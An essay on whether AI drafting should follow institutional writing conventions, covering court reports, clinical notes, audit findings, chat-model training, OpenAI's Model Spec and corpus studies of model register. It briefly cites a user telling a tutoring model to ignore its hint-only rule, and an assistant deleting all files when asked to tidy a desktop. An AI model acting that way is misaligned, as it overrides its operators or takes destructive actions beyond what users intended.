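# Matching Institutional Register and Genre Conventions as an Alignment Target

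## What register and genre are, and how language models come to write as they do

Linguists describe how a text fits its occasion in terms of register, the kind of wording used throughout the text, and genre, the parts readers expect it to have. Both now matter in practice for AI because people ask language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, to draft documents for courts, hospitals and audit offices, where readers have long relied on conventions of writing. If a draft has the facts right but doesn't follow those conventions, it is not obvious whether the model has done what its user asked. That is a question for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

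A small invented case shows how much can change while the facts stay put. Sam, who is four, has a bruise on his left upper arm, and his mother says that he fell off a swing. His aunt asks a chat assistant about it and gets this reply:

> Poor Sam! It sounds like he picked up a nasty bruise when he came off the swing. Tumbles like this are really common at his age, so try not to worry, but do keep an eye on it.

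A doctor who examines him writes:

> S: Mother reports fall from swing yesterday. O: 3 cm bruise L upper arm, non-tender.

A child protection worker who has visited the home writes, for a court:

> On 3 March I saw a bruise about three centimetres long on Sam's left upper arm. Ms Reed told me that Sam had fallen from a swing the day before. I have not spoken to anyone who saw the fall.

The reply to the aunt repeatedly addresses and comforts her, and it presents the mother's account as fact. The doctor's note has no full sentences, but it puts what someone told the doctor after S and what the doctor found after O. In the court report, the worker makes the same distinction with verbs ("I saw", "told me") and uses the last sentence to state something they do not know. Each passage would be odd in place of the others, since the aunt could do little with "L upper arm, non-tender" and a magistrate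 has no use for "poor Sam".

The linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad supply the usual vocabulary for these differences. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, they treat register, genre and style as three perspectives from which an analyst can look at the same document.

A register, in their account, is a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use. To describe one, the analyst first identifies who is writing or speaking to whom, and for what purpose. The analyst then looks for linguistic features that are frequent across many texts from that situation, and explains why they suit it. A linguistic feature is any countable property of text, such as the rate of passives or of nouns made from verbs ("removal" from "remove"). Conversation has many questions and uses of "I" and "you" because two people are present and talking to each other. News reports have few of these because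 a reporter addresses nobody in particular and seldom has reason to mention her own feelings.

Hardly any feature belongs to one register alone. Conversation and news reports both use nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions. One sentence is therefore rarely enough to tell whether a text is in the right register, and describing a register requires a representative sample of it. Registers can also be defined broadly or narrowly, and no single level is the correct one. Biber and Conrad count academic prose, medical research articles, and the methods sections of experimental medical articles all as registers. By the same reasoning, clinical writing and the notes of one hospital's night nurses are both registers, and a model could match the first but not the second.

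Genre analysis examines the conventional structure of a complete text, such as the way a letter opens and closes. A genre feature may occur only once, often at the beginning or the end. A page from the middle of a judgment is enough to show its register, but only the whole judgment shows whether it ends, as it should, with the court's orders. Style, the third perspective, concerns frequent features, as register does, but these reflect the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period rather than the situation. For example, the citation of authority throughout a judgment is a feature of register, while a judge's fondness for short sentences is a feature of style.

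Biber and Conrad also hold that register features are functional, while genre features are often merely conventional. This distinction is less clear in institutional documents. The headings of a clinical note occur once each, which makes them genre features, but they also help the next doctor who opens the file find information. It is safer to classify features by where they occur, since register features appear throughout a text and genre features appear in fixed places. "Convention" can then cover any of an institution's writing norms, of either kind, whether they are written down or learned from colleagues. An institutional document is a text that an organisation issues or files and that other people act on.

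Correct content does not guarantee correct register. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) build on Biber's list of 67 countable features. They write that an accurate text can still strike human readers as unnatural because its features do not occur at the rates readers expect in that situation. They add that such a text may also fail to serve its purpose, which is the more serious problem for an institutional document.

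### Three institutional documents

The court report about Sam follows the conventions of a real document, the protection application report of the Australian state of Victoria. OVIC (2024), the office of the state's information commissioner, describes it as a report to the Children's Court that informs decisions about whether a child requires protection. Practitioners find their instructions in the Child Protection Manual's *Preparing the court report* (2026). The report may deal only with matters relevant to whether the child is in need of protection. Within that limit it has to cover:

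- the reasons for the application, and how they relate to the grounds in the legislation
- why the child cannot be adequately protected without a court order
- the supports and services the family has already had
- which of the child's rights and best-interests principles apply, and how the department has considered them
- the child's present circumstances, including care and contact arrangements, needs, views and wishes
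- the consequences and probability of harm.

By genre convention, the practitioner lists the protective concerns as dot points without elaboration, because a section on the evidence for them follows. The orders the department wants from the court go in a separate recommendation report, which the practitioner submits once the court is satisfied that the child is in need of protection or that another legal ground applies.

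The manual also covers wording in detail. Practitioners write "I" rather than "the worker", refer to parents by an honorific or by full name, and keep their sentences short. They must identify the source of all information and label a statement an allegation if there is little or no independent evidence for it. They must give the court everything it needs for its decision, including information that does not support their own recommendation. If the family could not or would not take part in the assessment, the report has to describe the attempts to involve them and how their absence limited the work. The author may later have to give evidence in person, and the parents and their lawyers will have copies of the report. The manual also forbids practitioners to generate a court report with AI in any form, so a model has no legitimate part in writing one in Victoria at present. Court reports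 are still a useful example because so many of their conventions are written down.

The SOAP (subjective, objective, assessment and plan) note is among the most widespread forms of clinical note. StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, traces the layout to Larry Weed, almost fifty years ago. The subjective section records what the patient, or someone close to the patient, reports, including the main complaint, its history, how bad it is and what makes it worse. The objective section holds vital signs, examination findings, laboratory data and imaging. The assessment draws on both to list the patient's problems in order of importance and the possible diagnoses from most to least likely, with the reasoning behind them. The plan sets out further tests for each problem and the reasons for them, along with treatment, referrals and what to tell the patient.

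Clinicians often mix up the first two headings. "Stomach pain" is a symptom, which the patient describes, so it belongs under "subjective". "Abdominal tenderness to palpation" is a sign, which the clinician finds by pressing, so it belongs under "objective". In Sam's case, the fall goes under S and the bruise under O. The doctor's opinion on whether such a fall would leave such a bruise would go under A, which the two-line note above does not have.

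The order of the headings matters less than their content. Some clinicians write APSO notes, which put the assessment and plan at the top so that a colleague in a hurry sees them first. StatPearls treats this as a change in presentation only, since the assessment still has to rest on the subjective and objective material. It also notes that the format has no place to record change over time. One extension, SOAPE, adds a final E to remind clinicians to assess how well the plan has worked.

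The third document is the audit finding, the unit from which auditors build much of a report. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, issues the generally accepted government auditing standards (GAGAS). GAO's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits* gives a finding four elements. The criteria are the required or desired state of affairs, which may come from a law, contract, standard or benchmark. The condition is the situation that exists. The cause is whatever is responsible for the difference between the criteria and the condition, and the effect is the consequence of that difference.

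Suppose a city requires two officials to approve every payment above $10,000 (criteria). Auditors test 60 such payments and find that 14 had only one approval (condition). The payment software accepted a single approval (cause), and the city paid two invoices twice (effect). Auditors develop these elements only as far as the audit's objectives require, so a finding without a stated cause is not necessarily defective. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement* applies the same four elements to performance audits, which examine how well a programme works. The current edition of the standards, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), covers performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025, and GAO's summary of its changes lists none to the elements of a finding.

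According to GAO's *Report Content*, the report containing the findings should give the audit's objectives, scope and methodology, its results, a summary of the responsible officials' views and, where applicable, the nature of any confidential information omitted. Recommendations should address the cause of the problem, which in the example is the software. GAO's guidance on register is that auditors should relate the number of cases they found to the number they examined, and avoid adjectives and adverbs that characterise the evidence in a way that implies criticism. An auditor would write "14 of the 60 payments tested" rather than "an alarming number of payments".

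### From base model to chat assistant

A language model acquires its way of writing in stages. It begins as a base model, which developers train only to predict text. Given a passage from a very large collection, the model assigns probabilities to the next word or piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. To predict court judgments well, the model has to learn how they are usually written. A base model therefore picks up many registers without explicit instruction, each roughly to the extent that its training text contains it. Published judgments and audit reports are plentiful, while real clinical notes and child protection reports are presumably much scarcer because they are confidential.

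A base model is awkward to use. It tends to continue the first lines of an audit report by writing more of the report and inventing the auditors' results. If asked to write an audit report, it may produce a second request, as though it were continuing a list of exercises. Nieth and colleagues leave base models out of their comparison because models with no further training tend not to follow instructions.

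Instruction tuning teaches a language model to answer requests. Developers continue training the model on examples that pair a request with a good response, written by people or other models. The model is still trained to predict text, but now it predicts the response given the request. It also learns the usual length, layout and tone of answers, because these are as much a part of the examples as the content is.

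The next stage is preference training, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces two or more responses to the same request, and a person picks the best. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and a response and gives a higher score to the kind of response people tended to pick. The chat model then responds to many requests, the reward model scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, since optimising heavily for the score alone can produce high-scoring text that reads badly. In some variants another model makes the choices instead of people, and some methods train the chat model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Developers also train models on tasks whose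 answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, but a court report cannot be checked so simply.

A principal is a person or organisation that the model acts for and whose instructions it follows. When a hospital sets up a drafting tool and a doctor asks it to draft a note, both the hospital and the doctor are principals. Another doctor who reads the note the next week is not a principal, even though the note is written largely for her.

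The alignment target is what developers intend to train a model to do, which can differ from what the training rewards without anyone noticing. A reward model reflects the choices of the people who compared the responses, and those people may never have had to act on an audit report. Whether an institution's conventions belong in the target depends on what the principals are asking for. It is a separate, empirical question whether training leads a model to follow them.

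Register drift is a model's systematic departure from the register its task calls for, usually towards the style of a chat assistant. A crude example would be a court report on Sam that called the bruise "nasty" and closed by reassuring the reader. Because register is a matter of frequency, the evidence for drift is a tendency across many documents, not one stray adjective. A draft can also drift while keeping its genre, as when a court report has all its headings but its sentences are still written like the reply to Sam's aunt.

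## Why an institution's writing conventions are part of what it asks for

When an audit manager tells a colleague to "draft the finding on payment approvals," she expects the draft to include the elements of a finding, the number of exceptions next to the number of payments tested, and the department's response, and to avoid adjectives that imply blame. She would send back a draft that didn't follow these conventions, and her colleague could hardly defend it by saying she never asked for them.

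The argument for counting conventions as part of a model's alignment target generalises from this case:

1. A person who requests an institutional document states only a few of the requirements that the draft has to meet.
2. That person leaves the rest unsaid because the institution has already settled them, and expects whoever takes on the task to know them or look them up.
3. A model that accepts the request takes on the same task as a colleague would.
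4. The request therefore includes the unsaid requirements, and a draft that ignores them fails the request even if every fact in it is right.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is a claim about what the principal means, so evidence about the principal can defeat it. For example, a manager who wants three lines to read out at a meeting is not asking for a full finding. The step also covers only conventions that the model could know. GAO's standards are public, but only an office's staff may know that it puts dollar amounts in headings. A model that hasn't been told about that habit can at most ask about the office's conventions.

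In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), researchers collected 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and built an automated check for each, which people validated. Stating all the requirements in a single prompt made performance worse, because the models had trouble following long, complex instructions. When prompts omitted some of the requirements, the models often met them anyway, but inconsistently, and this behaviour was more likely to degrade when the model changed.

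Newer models probably cope better with long prompts, but a manager can't list requirements she no longer notices. Whether a draft meets those requirements depends on the model's default behavior, which training largely determines.

### What conventions do for readers

An institution's writing conventions are worth following because they help a reader who wasn't there when the text was written and usually can't ask the writer questions. That is a better reason to follow them than their being unstated requirements.

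These conventions separate what the writer observed, what others told the writer, and what the writer concluded, as in the note and the court report about Sam. A second doctor who doubts the first one's diagnosis can then go back to the examination findings and draw her own conclusion.

Conventions also fix how strong a hedge is. In a Victorian court report, "allegation" has a set meaning, unlike "apparently" in conversation, which means whatever the speaker intends. Accountants write "in our opinion" after an audit, and write that nothing "has come to our attention" after a review, which involves much less testing. A banker deciding on a loan needs to know the difference, though a layperson might think the two phrases are equivalent.

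Putting facts in fixed places saves readers time, most obviously when a doctor opens a file in the middle of the night. It also makes gaps visible. If a report normally follows each finding with a paragraph for the department's response, a reader notices when one is missing. In free-form prose, most readers would not notice the same omission, and it might only mean that the writer didn't think of including the response.

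Finally, conventions make clear who is accountable. "I saw a bruise" identifies a witness whom a lawyer can question. When a recommendation is addressed to a named official, the council knows whom to ask next year.

### One finding, written twice

Take the city from the earlier example, whose payment software accepted one approval instead of two. Its auditors might write up the problem like this:

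> **Finding 3: Payments above $10,000 with only one approval**
>
> Section 12 of the City's Purchasing Policy requires two officials to approve every payment above $10,000.
>
> We tested 60 payments selected at random from the 1,140 above $10,000 that the City made in the year to 30 June 2026. For 14 of the 60, the payment record showed only one approval.
>
> The payment software released payments after a single approval. The system administrator told us that an update in August 2025 had removed the check for a second approval. We could not obtain records of the update.
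>
> Two of the 14 payments, totalling $31,400, were for invoices that the City had already paid. A second official might have noticed the duplicates.
>
> We recommend that the Director of Finance set the software to require two approvals for every payment above $10,000.
>
> The Director agreed and told us that the City had recovered $12,900 of the $31,400. We have not verified the recovery.

The first four paragraphs give the criteria, condition, cause and effect, and the last two give the recommendation and the official's response. From the same notes, a chat assistant might produce this:

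> A significant number of the City's larger payments went out with one approval instead of two because a software update removed the second approval check. The City paid two invoices twice, resulting in $31,400 in duplicate payments, and has already recovered some of the money. Switching the check back on will help prevent similar errors.

If the administrator and the Director told the auditors the truth, the chat version contains no factual error. A reader of it still can't tell:

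- how common the problem is. From 14 exceptions in a random sample of 60, a statistician can estimate with 95% confidence that between about 14% and 35% of the 1,140 payments had a single approval, or roughly 160 to 400 payments. Nobody can calculate anything from "a significant number".
- what rule the City broke. "Instead of two" could refer to a law, a policy or the auditors' own idea of good practice.
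- which payments the auditors looked at, and from what period.
- that the story about the update comes from one employee, with no records to support it.
- whether the missing approvals had anything to do with the duplicate payments. The auditors wrote "might", while the heading "Why it matters" invites the reader to assume a connection.
- how much money is still outstanding, and that the auditors have not checked the recovery.
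- who has to change the software, and whether that person has agreed to do it.

A council member deciding whether to order a check of the other 1,080 payments would need several of these.

In practice, the conventions prompt a writer to include the things the chat version leaves out. An auditor who has to fill a paragraph on criteria will look up the policy, and one who has to put the number of exceptions next to the number tested will not write "a significant number". A friendly text could include all of these things and would serve the council nearly as well, though it would take longer to search. Its writer would still be following most of the conventions that matter and would have changed only the tone.

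### What OpenAI has published about unstated standards

Some developers publish documents that set out how they want their models to behave, and these are the closest thing to an official statement of the alignment target. One of the most detailed is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). This section uses the version of 27 October 2025, which OpenAI revised on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, those revisions mainly concerned teenage users, false premises, and models' capabilities and limits, along with minor edits. The notes list no change to the rules discussed here.

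OpenAI wants a model to consider "the underlying intent and context" of an instruction as well as its literal wording. The model should also consider the plausible implicit goals of everyone with a stake in the result, including third parties. That would include the council member who reads the finding, even though she gives the model no instructions.

Each instruction has one of five levels of authority. OpenAI controls the top two, root and system. The developer, the business that builds a product on the model, comes next, followed by the user. Guidelines are the lowest level and are defaults that context alone can override. Much of OpenAI's guidance on style is at this level. The model should sound "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend", be warm, and express uncertainty in conversational phrases such as "I think". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026)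 describes defaults of tone and style as "designed to be implicitly steerable". By contrast, only explicit instructions can override truthfulness and objectivity.

These rules support the argument from unstated requirements in the audit manager's case. Her request for a finding is a contextual cue, so it should switch off the conversational defaults without her having to mention them. Under the same rules, only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness, so a model can't infer permission to write something false from the way an institution usually writes.

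OpenAI's rules don't fit institutional documents perfectly. OpenAI places some style rules at the user level, including one that the assistant should be "generally hopeful and positive". The rule's wording doesn't separate how the assistant talks to its user from the documents it drafts for other people, so read literally, it would apply to an audit finding unless someone explicitly turned it off. A more sensible reading limits it to how the assistant talks to its user. OpenAI also divides the model's work into live conversation and output that goes straight into software. A draft finding is neither, since the user is in conversation with the model but the document addresses someone else. Where OpenAI requires a model to follow a format's specification, its examples are Markdown, code, JSON and LaTeX. A program can often catch errors in those formats, but no program rejects an audit finding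 for lacking criteria.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well models follow its Model Spec. OpenAI describes the tests as covering as many of the document's assertions as possible with a small number of examples. Because they test whether models follow OpenAI's own rules, a model could do well on them without anyone having compared its drafts with an audit office's manual.

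### Capability, taste or alignment

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think "alignment" is the wrong word. To the sceptic, a model that writes a chatty finding is just bad at writing findings, as another model might be bad at organic chemistry. The sceptic expects better models to fix that and considers whatever remains a matter of taste.

Some of an institution's writing conventions are matters of taste, but others convey information. If an audit report doesn't state how many payments were tested, a council member can't tell whether the auditors found 14 exceptions in 60 payments or in 1,140.

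Capability is harder to judge because a bad draft can come from either a lack of skill or a poor default. One test is to give the model the office's manual and tell it exactly what the office wants. If it still can't write a finding, it lacks the skill. If it writes a good finding with those instructions and a chatty one without them, the problem is its default behavior. OpenAI draws a related distinction between types of risk. It counts misunderstanding the task under "misaligned goals", as when a user asks an assistant to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files. It counts incorrect medication dosages as execution errors. By that standard, a finding with the wrong total is an execution error, while one written as a pep talk is closer to misunderstanding the task, though far less serious than deleting the files.

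The results in *What Prompts Don't Say* offer some support for both unreliable defaults and limited capability as explanations for why models miss unstated requirements. Models that often met such requirements must have had the skill to do so, which suggests that their defaults were unreliable. But working out which unstated requirements apply is also a skill, and the trouble with long prompts looks like a capability limit. Real failures probably have both causes.

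The label matters because it affects the remedy. A more capable model will know more about what auditors expect, but it won't necessarily write that way if its training rewards something else. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the company's specification. It also argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields with objective measures of success, such as mathematics, but can't by itself decide trade-offs between values. Auditors face a small trade-off of this kind between reassuring readers and telling them how little could be verified, and an institution's conventions record how it has already made that choice.

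### When principals disagree

The other objection is that there may be no single target to align to. Suppose the auditor using the drafting tool wants a gentle finding because she has to work with the Finance Department again next year, but her office's manual requires a full one. The head of the office wants to call the number of exceptions "alarming" because the council has ignored the problem before. The profession's standards advise against such adjectives.

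OpenAI settles part of this by ranking a developer's instructions above a user's when the two conflict. In one of its examples, a tutoring service has told the model to give only hints, and a pupil who tells it to ignore that and solve the problem still gets a hint. If the audit office built the drafting tool and put its manual into the instructions, the auditor can soften whatever the manual leaves open, but she can't drop the criteria. If the office gave no instructions, the manual is only evidence of what she probably wants, and she can overrule it.

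The profession has no rank because it isn't a party to the conversation. Under the same rules, a quoted document has no authority unless a principal delegates it. An office delegates authority to GAO's standards when it tells the model to follow them. Delegation can also be implicit. According to OpenAI, the October 2025 revision clarified that models may in some cases treat relevant tool results as having authority, where this fits what the user intends. A model that looks up the auditing standards while drafting a finding could therefore follow them without a specific instruction.

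OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may push back politely but respects the user's final decision. Such an assistant would point out that the standards advise against "alarming", then use the word if the office insisted. An instruction to hide how many payments the auditors tested would be more serious, because following it would mislead the council, which is not there to object. Ranking the principals does not resolve that case, because the council, which would be harmed, is not one of them.

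Most disagreements are narrower than this. The auditor, her office and the profession all want the finding to identify the rule that the City broke. Two doctors might edit the same draft note differently, partly from personal preference, but neither would move the mother's account of Sam's fall into the section for examination findings. A model can follow the many conventions its principals agree on and ask about the rest.

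### How strongly a convention binds

The weight a convention deserves depends on what happens when a writer drops it. Someone may refuse the document, a reader may lose something the convention provided, or a colleague may merely notice that the document looks odd.

Some conventions determine whether a document is valid. Suppose the city's charter forbids the auditor to publish a finding, however clear, without the department's written response. A model should treat that rule like an explicit instruction, even if the user wants a shorter draft. If the response has not arrived, the model should leave a marked gap and tell the user, since inventing a response would be far worse than having none. The four elements of a finding are not strictly required for validity, because a finding can sometimes omit one of them.

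Many more conventions help readers without affecting validity. Examples are "14 of the 60", "told us" and the order of the paragraphs. A model should follow them by default, but a principal can set them aside, and a different arrangement sometimes serves the same purpose. An APSO note, for instance, reorders the sections of a SOAP note but keeps the distinctions between them. A model has more freedom to change an arrangement than to drop a distinction. If a user asks for a change that would make the text less useful to readers, the model should say what readers would lose and then do as the user decides, unless the result would deceive readers.

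The rest is habit, such as writing "it was noted during the course of the audit that" where "we found that" would do. A model still has some reason to follow these habits, because a draft in the house style saves an editor time. But even a brief request from the user overrides them, and if a habit makes the text harder to read, the model can suggest something plainer.

When a user asks a model to change one aspect of a text, OpenAI wants the model to leave everything else alone, though in a conversation it may mention other changes that seem warranted. For example, a model asked to correct the spelling in a finding should not add a missing cause, but it can point out that the cause is missing.

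Outsiders often find it hard to tell a habit from a convention that helps readers. The writer of a Victorian court report may have to give evidence about it, which is a reason to write "I" instead of "the worker", though the choice looks like a matter of taste. An official-looking heading, on the other hand, may survive only because nobody has updated the template. When a model can't tell the difference, it should usually keep the convention, unless the convention itself misleads readers, because keeping a useless one adds only a few words and readers may never find out that a useful one is missing.

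## Comparing machine and human writing by counting linguistic features

Register conventions are the easiest of an institution's conventions to measure, because a program can count linguistic features in thousands of documents. Linguists had a method for this decades before chat assistants existed.

### Biber's features and dimensions

Douglas Biber published the method in 1988. A program labels every word in a text with its part of speech, then measures about 67 features, including past-tense verbs, first-person pronouns, nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives), hedges such as "almost", and average word length. Most counts are converted to rates per 1,000 words so that texts of different lengths can be compared. The court-report passage about Sam has three first-person pronouns in 40 words, or 75 per 1,000. One more "I" would raise the rate to nearly 100, so rates from a passage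 this short mean very little. Nieth and colleagues treat 400 words as the length at which the counts become stable.

Because a list of 67 rates is hard to interpret, Biber next looked for features that rise and fall together. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns tend to be common in stories, which are mostly about what other people did, and rare in contracts. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, sorts features into such groups, and the analyst then works out what the features in each group have in common. Biber obtained six groups, which linguists call dimensions, from texts in 23 registers.

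| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved: "you", present tense, contractions, verbs such as "think" | Informational: nouns, long words, adjectives before nouns |
| 2 | Narrative: past tense, "he", "she", "they" | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Situation-dependent reference: "here", "now", "yesterday" | Explicit reference: clauses with "which" or "who", nominalisations |
| 4 | Open persuasion: "should", "must", "if" clauses | Neutral exposition |
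| 5 | Abstract: passives, connectors such as "therefore" | Non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaboration on the spot: "that" clauses after verbs, "this" and "these" | Integrated information |

To place a text on a dimension, the analyst expresses each rate as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. The analyst then adds the values for features at one end of the dimension and subtracts the values for features at the other, sometimes with weights. Suppose a letter is two standard deviations above average for "you", one above for contractions and one below for nouns. Its involvement score from those three features would be 2 + 1 − (−1) = 4. The chat assistant's reply to Sam's aunt would also score high, and the doctor's note would score very low.

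### Asking models to continue a human text

The fullest application of Biber's features to language models is *Do LLMs write like humans?* by Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025). They started with 12,000 English texts of six kinds: academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, transcribed speech, and film and television scripts. From each text they took two consecutive passages of about 500 words. A model was given the first passage and told to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. The researchers compared its continuation with the second passage, which the human author had written. The two human passages therefore shared an author, topic and occasion, and the model had a generous sample of the style it was supposed to match.

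They ran six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and four versions of Meta's Llama 3, in two sizes, each both as a base model and after instruction tuning. Some models refused some of the texts or gave unusable answers, which left 8,290 texts with a continuation from all six.

GPT-4o's continuations differed from the human ones most clearly in grammar:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people |
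|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "…, resulting in $31,400 in duplicate payments" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That the City paid twice is clear" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalisation | "the removal of the check" | 2.1 times |
| Phrases joined by "and" | "laws and policies" | 1.9 times |
| Passive with no agent | "The invoices were paid twice" | about half |

The first example comes from the chat version of the audit finding. Constructions like it fit a lot of information into one sentence but tend to leave out who did what. "Resulting in" adds a consequence without giving it a subject or showing how the writer knows. The low rate of passives is harder to judge, because auditors whose office writes "we tested" need few passives, while passives are traditionally common in scientific methods sections.

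The base versions of Llama 3 used most features at close to human rates. The instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, used participial clauses at two to five times the human rate and nominalisations at one and a half to two times. Size made little difference to how the Llama models departed from human writing. A base model and its tuned version learn from the same text, so the tuning must account for most of the gap between them. Reinhart and colleagues could not trace the cause any further because the developers have not published their tuning procedures.

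Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its continuations. Such words also appear in novels, but they stand out in a news report or an academic article.

To check whether a few extreme texts accounted for these averages, the researchers used a classifier to predict each passage's source from its Biber counts alone. The seven possible sources were human writers and six models. The classifier was right 66% of the time, against 14% for random guessing, and most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model. It classified only 4.2% of the machine-written passages as human. Classifiers that distinguished human writing from a single model's typically reached 93% to 98% accuracy, even on a collection of texts they had not been trained on. They did much worse on research abstracts by the older GPT-3.5,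 so there may be no single style common to all machine writing.

All six models date from 2024, so the exact ratios are unlikely to hold for a model that an audit office would buy today. The contrast between base and tuned models is more likely to last, and other researchers have looked for it elsewhere.

### Base and tuned models in English, Czech and the news

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave 16 models the opening 500 words of British English and Czech texts and scored the continuations on Biber-style dimensions. They also measured how much style shifts within human-written texts. In the English collection, the second part of a human text was on average 1.5 points more informational than the first. So they divided each model's shift by the standard error of the shift between the two human parts, then combined the dimensions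 into one overall distance per model.

In English, most models moved towards informational production, explicit reference and non-abstract information. This agrees well with the results for GPT-4o, because nominalisations and phrases joined by "and" belong to explicit reference, and passives to abstract information. The models barely moved on the narrative dimension. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human authors, with an overall shift about as large as the shift between the two parts of a human text. The tuned version of the same model failed completely on some texts. Davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, also did well, especially on explicit reference, where most of the others were far off.

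Models did much worse in Czech, where the best overall distance was nearly 40, almost as large as the worst English results. English made up 93% of the training data for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and no other language reached 2%. Some models, including all the true base models, could not produce usable Czech, so the comparison of base and tuned models covers only English. The English results may not apply to a Czech audit office's reports.

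The standing instructions that a company gives its model before any user types a request can change the model's style. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long standard instructions used in ChatGPT, its English style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under a short instruction. An office that tests a model with one set of instructions therefore can't rely on the results if it deploys the model with another.

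Milička and colleagues also compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a version that simply continues text, though that version had also had some tuning. On the first two dimensions, the chat version's writing shifted mainly in fiction and stayed about the same in news and academic prose. An audit report is already informational prose, so a tuned model's tendency towards dense, noun-heavy writing may be less visible there than in a short story. That tendency is also a different fault from the chattiness of the reply to Sam's aunt. The experiments measured only continuations of existing texts, so they provide little evidence about how often a model adds reassurance or a cheerful heading to a document it writes from scratch.

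*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compares the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* news articles from 2023 and 2025 with paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines and first three words. The older models were base models, and the newer ones, including GPT-4o, were instruction-tuned. The researchers used a detailed computer grammar of English, which identifies every construction in a sentence, instead of Biber's features. They then measured variety with the Shannon index, which ecologists use for species: H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each construction. Two constructions in equal use give 0.69, and a 90–10 split gives 0.33.

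The newspaper's range of constructions hardly changed between the two years, while the newer models used a narrower range than both the journalists and the older models. About a third of the journalists' sentences had 15 words or fewer, compared with 1% to 4% of the newer models' sentences. The newer models also used fewer names, dates and measurements, and GPT-4o seldom quoted anyone or used verbs such as "said". This matters more than sentence length in a court report or an audit finding, because readers depend on those details to see who reported what.

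Gude and colleagues cannot attribute all of this to tuning. Their newer models were also larger in most cases, were trained on more recent data, and were instructed to write a paragraph of two or three sentences, while the base models just continued the text.

### Describing the situation instead of showing the text

Nieth and colleagues object that a continuation test mostly shows whether a model can keep up a pattern that is already on the page. The test also differs from ordinary use, because people who want a draft finding don't supply the first half of it. The researchers instead described the situation to their models and left them to work out the register. For a conversation, they listed the speakers' ages, occupations and relationship, where they were and what they talked about. For a news article, they told the model that it wrote for a British newspaper and gave it a one-sentence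 summary of the story.

The five registers were spoken conversation, introductions to computational linguistics papers, wikiHow instructions, amateur fiction and BBC news. All the human texts were older than ChatGPT, so it could not have written them. The seven models were instruction-tuned and open, meaning that anyone can download them. Six came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, two from each, and the seventh was Apertus 70B, whose developers have also published its training data.

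To reduce the comparison to one number, the researchers treat each text as a point with 67 coordinates, one for each of Biber's features. The human texts in a register then form a cloud of points, and so do the model's. The distance between the clouds is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD². Its calculation needs a kernel, k, which is a function that gives two texts a similarity of 1 if all their rates are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. For m human texts x and n machine texts y:

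MMD²(X, Y) = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ)

This is the average similarity among the human texts, plus the average similarity among the machine texts, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If the two groups have the same distribution, the result is zero, because a human text resembles the machine texts as much as it resembles other human texts.

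In a toy case with one feature, two human texts have the values 0 and 1, and two machine texts have the values 2 and 3. The kernel exp(−d²/2) gives the similarity of two texts whose values differ by d. The similarity is 1 for a difference of 0, 0.607 for 1, 0.135 for 2 and 0.011 for 3.

- Among the human texts, where each text also pairs with itself, the average is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607) / 4 = 0.803.
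- The machine texts are equally far apart, so their average is also 0.803.
- Between the groups, the differences are 2, 3, 1 and 2, and the average is (0.135 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135) / 4 = 0.222.

MMD² is therefore 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.222, or about 1.16. It cannot exceed 2 with this kernel, so the two groups are far apart.

MMD² also detects differences that don't show up in the average. If the human texts had the values 0 and 3 and the machine texts 1 and 2, both groups would average 1.5, but MMD² would be about 0.57 because the machine values are closer together. This matters when a model writes only reports of typical length, while some real reports are shorter or longer.

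Even two sets of human texts differ, so Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate sets of 600 human texts from the same register and calculated the distance between them. The distance was below about 0.0025 in 95% of the draws, and this limit was roughly the same in all five registers. If a model wrote like people by this measure, the distance between its texts and human texts would also fall below the limit.

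No model matched human writing in any register. Conversation was the hardest, with distances that were a much larger multiple of the human baseline than those for wikiHow articles, and every model's conversations were less involved than real ones. The ranking of the models also changed between registers. The Qwen models came closest to people in conversation, fiction and news, and Apertus in academic introductions and instructions. Size did not determine the ranking, since the Qwen models did well against models more than twice as large. Because rankings change with the register, an office can't use one for news articles to tell which model writes the best audit findings.

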